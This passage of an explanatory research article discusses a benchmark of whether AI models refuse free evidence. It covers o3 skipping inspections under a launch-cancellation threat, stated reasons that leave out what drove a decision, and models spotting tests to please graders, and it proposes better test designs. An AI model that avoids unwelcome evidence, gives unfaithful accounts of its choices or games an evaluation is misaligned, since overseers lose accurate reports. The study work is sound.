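| Free, with no obligation | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Free, but must fix problems, which may delay or cancel the launch | 100% | 40% | 100% | 90% |
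| Cost of 60 points, with no obligation | 33% | 18% | 72% | 32% |

All four models always looked when looking lost them no points and carried no obligation. When looking lost them 60 points, they looked between 18 and 72 percent of the time. Losing that many points is worthwhile only when an issue is both likely and serious, so many of these refusals may have been correct.

Refusing free evidence is harder to explain. When Tafveez kept the duty to fix problems but removed the clause about delaying or cancelling the launch, o3 looked at the evidence in 86 percent of cases instead of 40, and Sonnet 4.6 in 96 percent instead of 90. The threat to the launch therefore affected o3 much more than the duty did.

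The threat can make refusing free evidence the higher-scoring choice. Suppose that finding an issue always cancels the launch. If the issue would have caused a failure, canceling saves 150 points, so with a 40 percent chance of an issue, a free look is worth 60 points. But if the issue had only a 10 percent chance of causing a failure, launching despite it would have been worth 75 points. A look then loses 30 points on average, because finding the issue cancels a launch that would probably have succeeded. The manufacturer's warranty on the pump creates the same strategic motive. The rate of 40 percent combines issues of different severity, so it doesn't show how many of o3's refusals were sensible.

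Other results don't fit a simple dislike of obligations. With a 60-point penalty, adding the duty and the cancellation clause made models look more often: GPT-5.5 went from 33 to 55 percent and Opus 4.8 from 72 to 96 percent. In the main benchmark's extreme condition, where asking for evidence could lead to cancellation, every model except o3 almost always looked, and o3 looked more than it did at the higher point penalties. Tafveez suggests that talk of duties and reviews may make inspection seem like a required procedure. If so, the wording can affect a model's choice more than the payoffs do.

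### What the models gave as reasons

The models explained each decision in a few sentences. Another language model classified 99 to 100 percent of the explanations for skipping as weighing expected costs and benefits, and none as strategic ignorance. An explanation counted as strategic ignorance only if it presented not knowing as useful in itself. A model could avoid that label just by mentioning the cost, whatever its actual reason for skipping.

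Tafveez checked the explanations by changing one feature of a scenario at a time and running it again. The cases were ones where the model had originally skipped the evidence:

- Removing the cost made the models inspect in 91 to 100 percent of cases, and they nearly always mentioned the change.
- Replacing vague background records with a named report that might exist changed 48 to 80 percent of decisions, but the models mentioned it only 20 to 68 percent of the time.
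- Raising the probability of an issue to 70 percent changed Sonnet 4.6's decision in 30 percent of cases, although it mentioned the increase in more than 90 percent.

The named report is the clearest evidence against relying on explanations, because it often changed the decision without appearing in the stated reasons. Sonnet 4.6's explanations are less suspicious, because an explanation can mention a higher probability, conclude that the report isn't worth its cost, and still be accurate.

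Explanations of what models did after looking were also hard to interpret. The classifier labeled 98 to 99 percent of the reasons for launching despite a finding as "rationalization". It applied that label to any explanation that played down the finding, including correct statements that a documentation error was harmless, so the high rate doesn't necessarily indicate widespread motivated reasoning.

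SAFE is a single-author preprint that covers four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which have since released newer ones. Each short written scenario openly offers the evidence, so the benchmark can't show whether a model would notice missing information by itself. The benchmark's severe issue also involves bias against a protected group, which changes the kind of harm as well as the amount.

The perfect result for free evidence does not rule out some tendency to avoid bad news. When a serious issue has a 40 percent chance of occurring, a free look is worth 60 points, so a model that treated bad news as a 20-point loss would still look every time.

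### Testing for unwelcome information

A better test gives the agent the same decision twice and changes only how unwelcome the answer might be. For the pump, both versions could use the usual probabilities and payoffs, with a free inspection. In the neutral version, another contractor serviced the pump last. In the unwelcome version, the agent serviced it, so a fault would mean its own work had failed. The inspection is worth 0.14 in both versions, so an agent that cares only about the pump should inspect equally often.

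1. Make looking free in every respect. Declining should take as many steps as inspecting, and the agent should face no duty, review or cancellation for having looked. Test those consequences separately, since they can give any agent a strategic reason to stay ignorant.
2. Calculate what looking is worth. State the chance of each result and the payoff of each action, including how often a fault causes harm, so that the agent doesn't have to guess what SAFE's models had to guess.
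3. Run both versions many times and compare the rates. If the agent skips equally often in both, it may be careless or saving effort. If it skips more often in the unwelcome version, that is evidence of avoidance.
4. Repeat the comparison with less valuable information. Raising the repair penalty from 0.3 to 0.95 reduces the worth of an inspection from 0.14 to 0.01. An agent with a comfort term of λ√p would then refuse once λ was above about 0.11 instead of 1.48.
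5. Vary the prior and the accuracy of the inspection, as for any agent that may have a comfort term.
6. Have someone else open the casing whether or not the agent did, and compare the result with the agent's report. This catches an agent that looks and then misreads what it finds.

The two versions may differ in the agent's beliefs as well as in how welcome the news is. An agent might trust its own repairs and act as if the chance of a sound pump were 0.95. The tester can check this by removing the option to inspect and lowering the repair penalty step by step. An agent that puts the chance at 0.8 should start repairing the pump once the penalty falls below 0.2, and one that puts it at 0.95 only once the penalty falls below 0.05. If the agent starts repairing at different penalties in the two versions, its beliefs differ and the comparison isn't fair.

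The number of runs matters because a rare refusal is easy to miss. An agent that refuses to look 5 percent of the time has about a 77 percent chance of looking every time in five runs, and about a 5 percent chance of looking every time in sixty.

A capable model may also recognize the test and behave as it thinks the tester wants. When Højmark and colleagues stated the grader's preferences in the prompt, some models treated the conflict between those preferences and the users' as a trap, and sided with the users because they expected a grader to reward that. Their method of training the belief into the model could work for inspections too. One copy of the pump agent would learn from documents that its grader rewards favorable reports while the owner wants accurate ones, and the other copy would learn the reverse. If the first copy inspects less often than the second, its belief about the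 grader affects whether it looks, even if its explanations never mention a grader.
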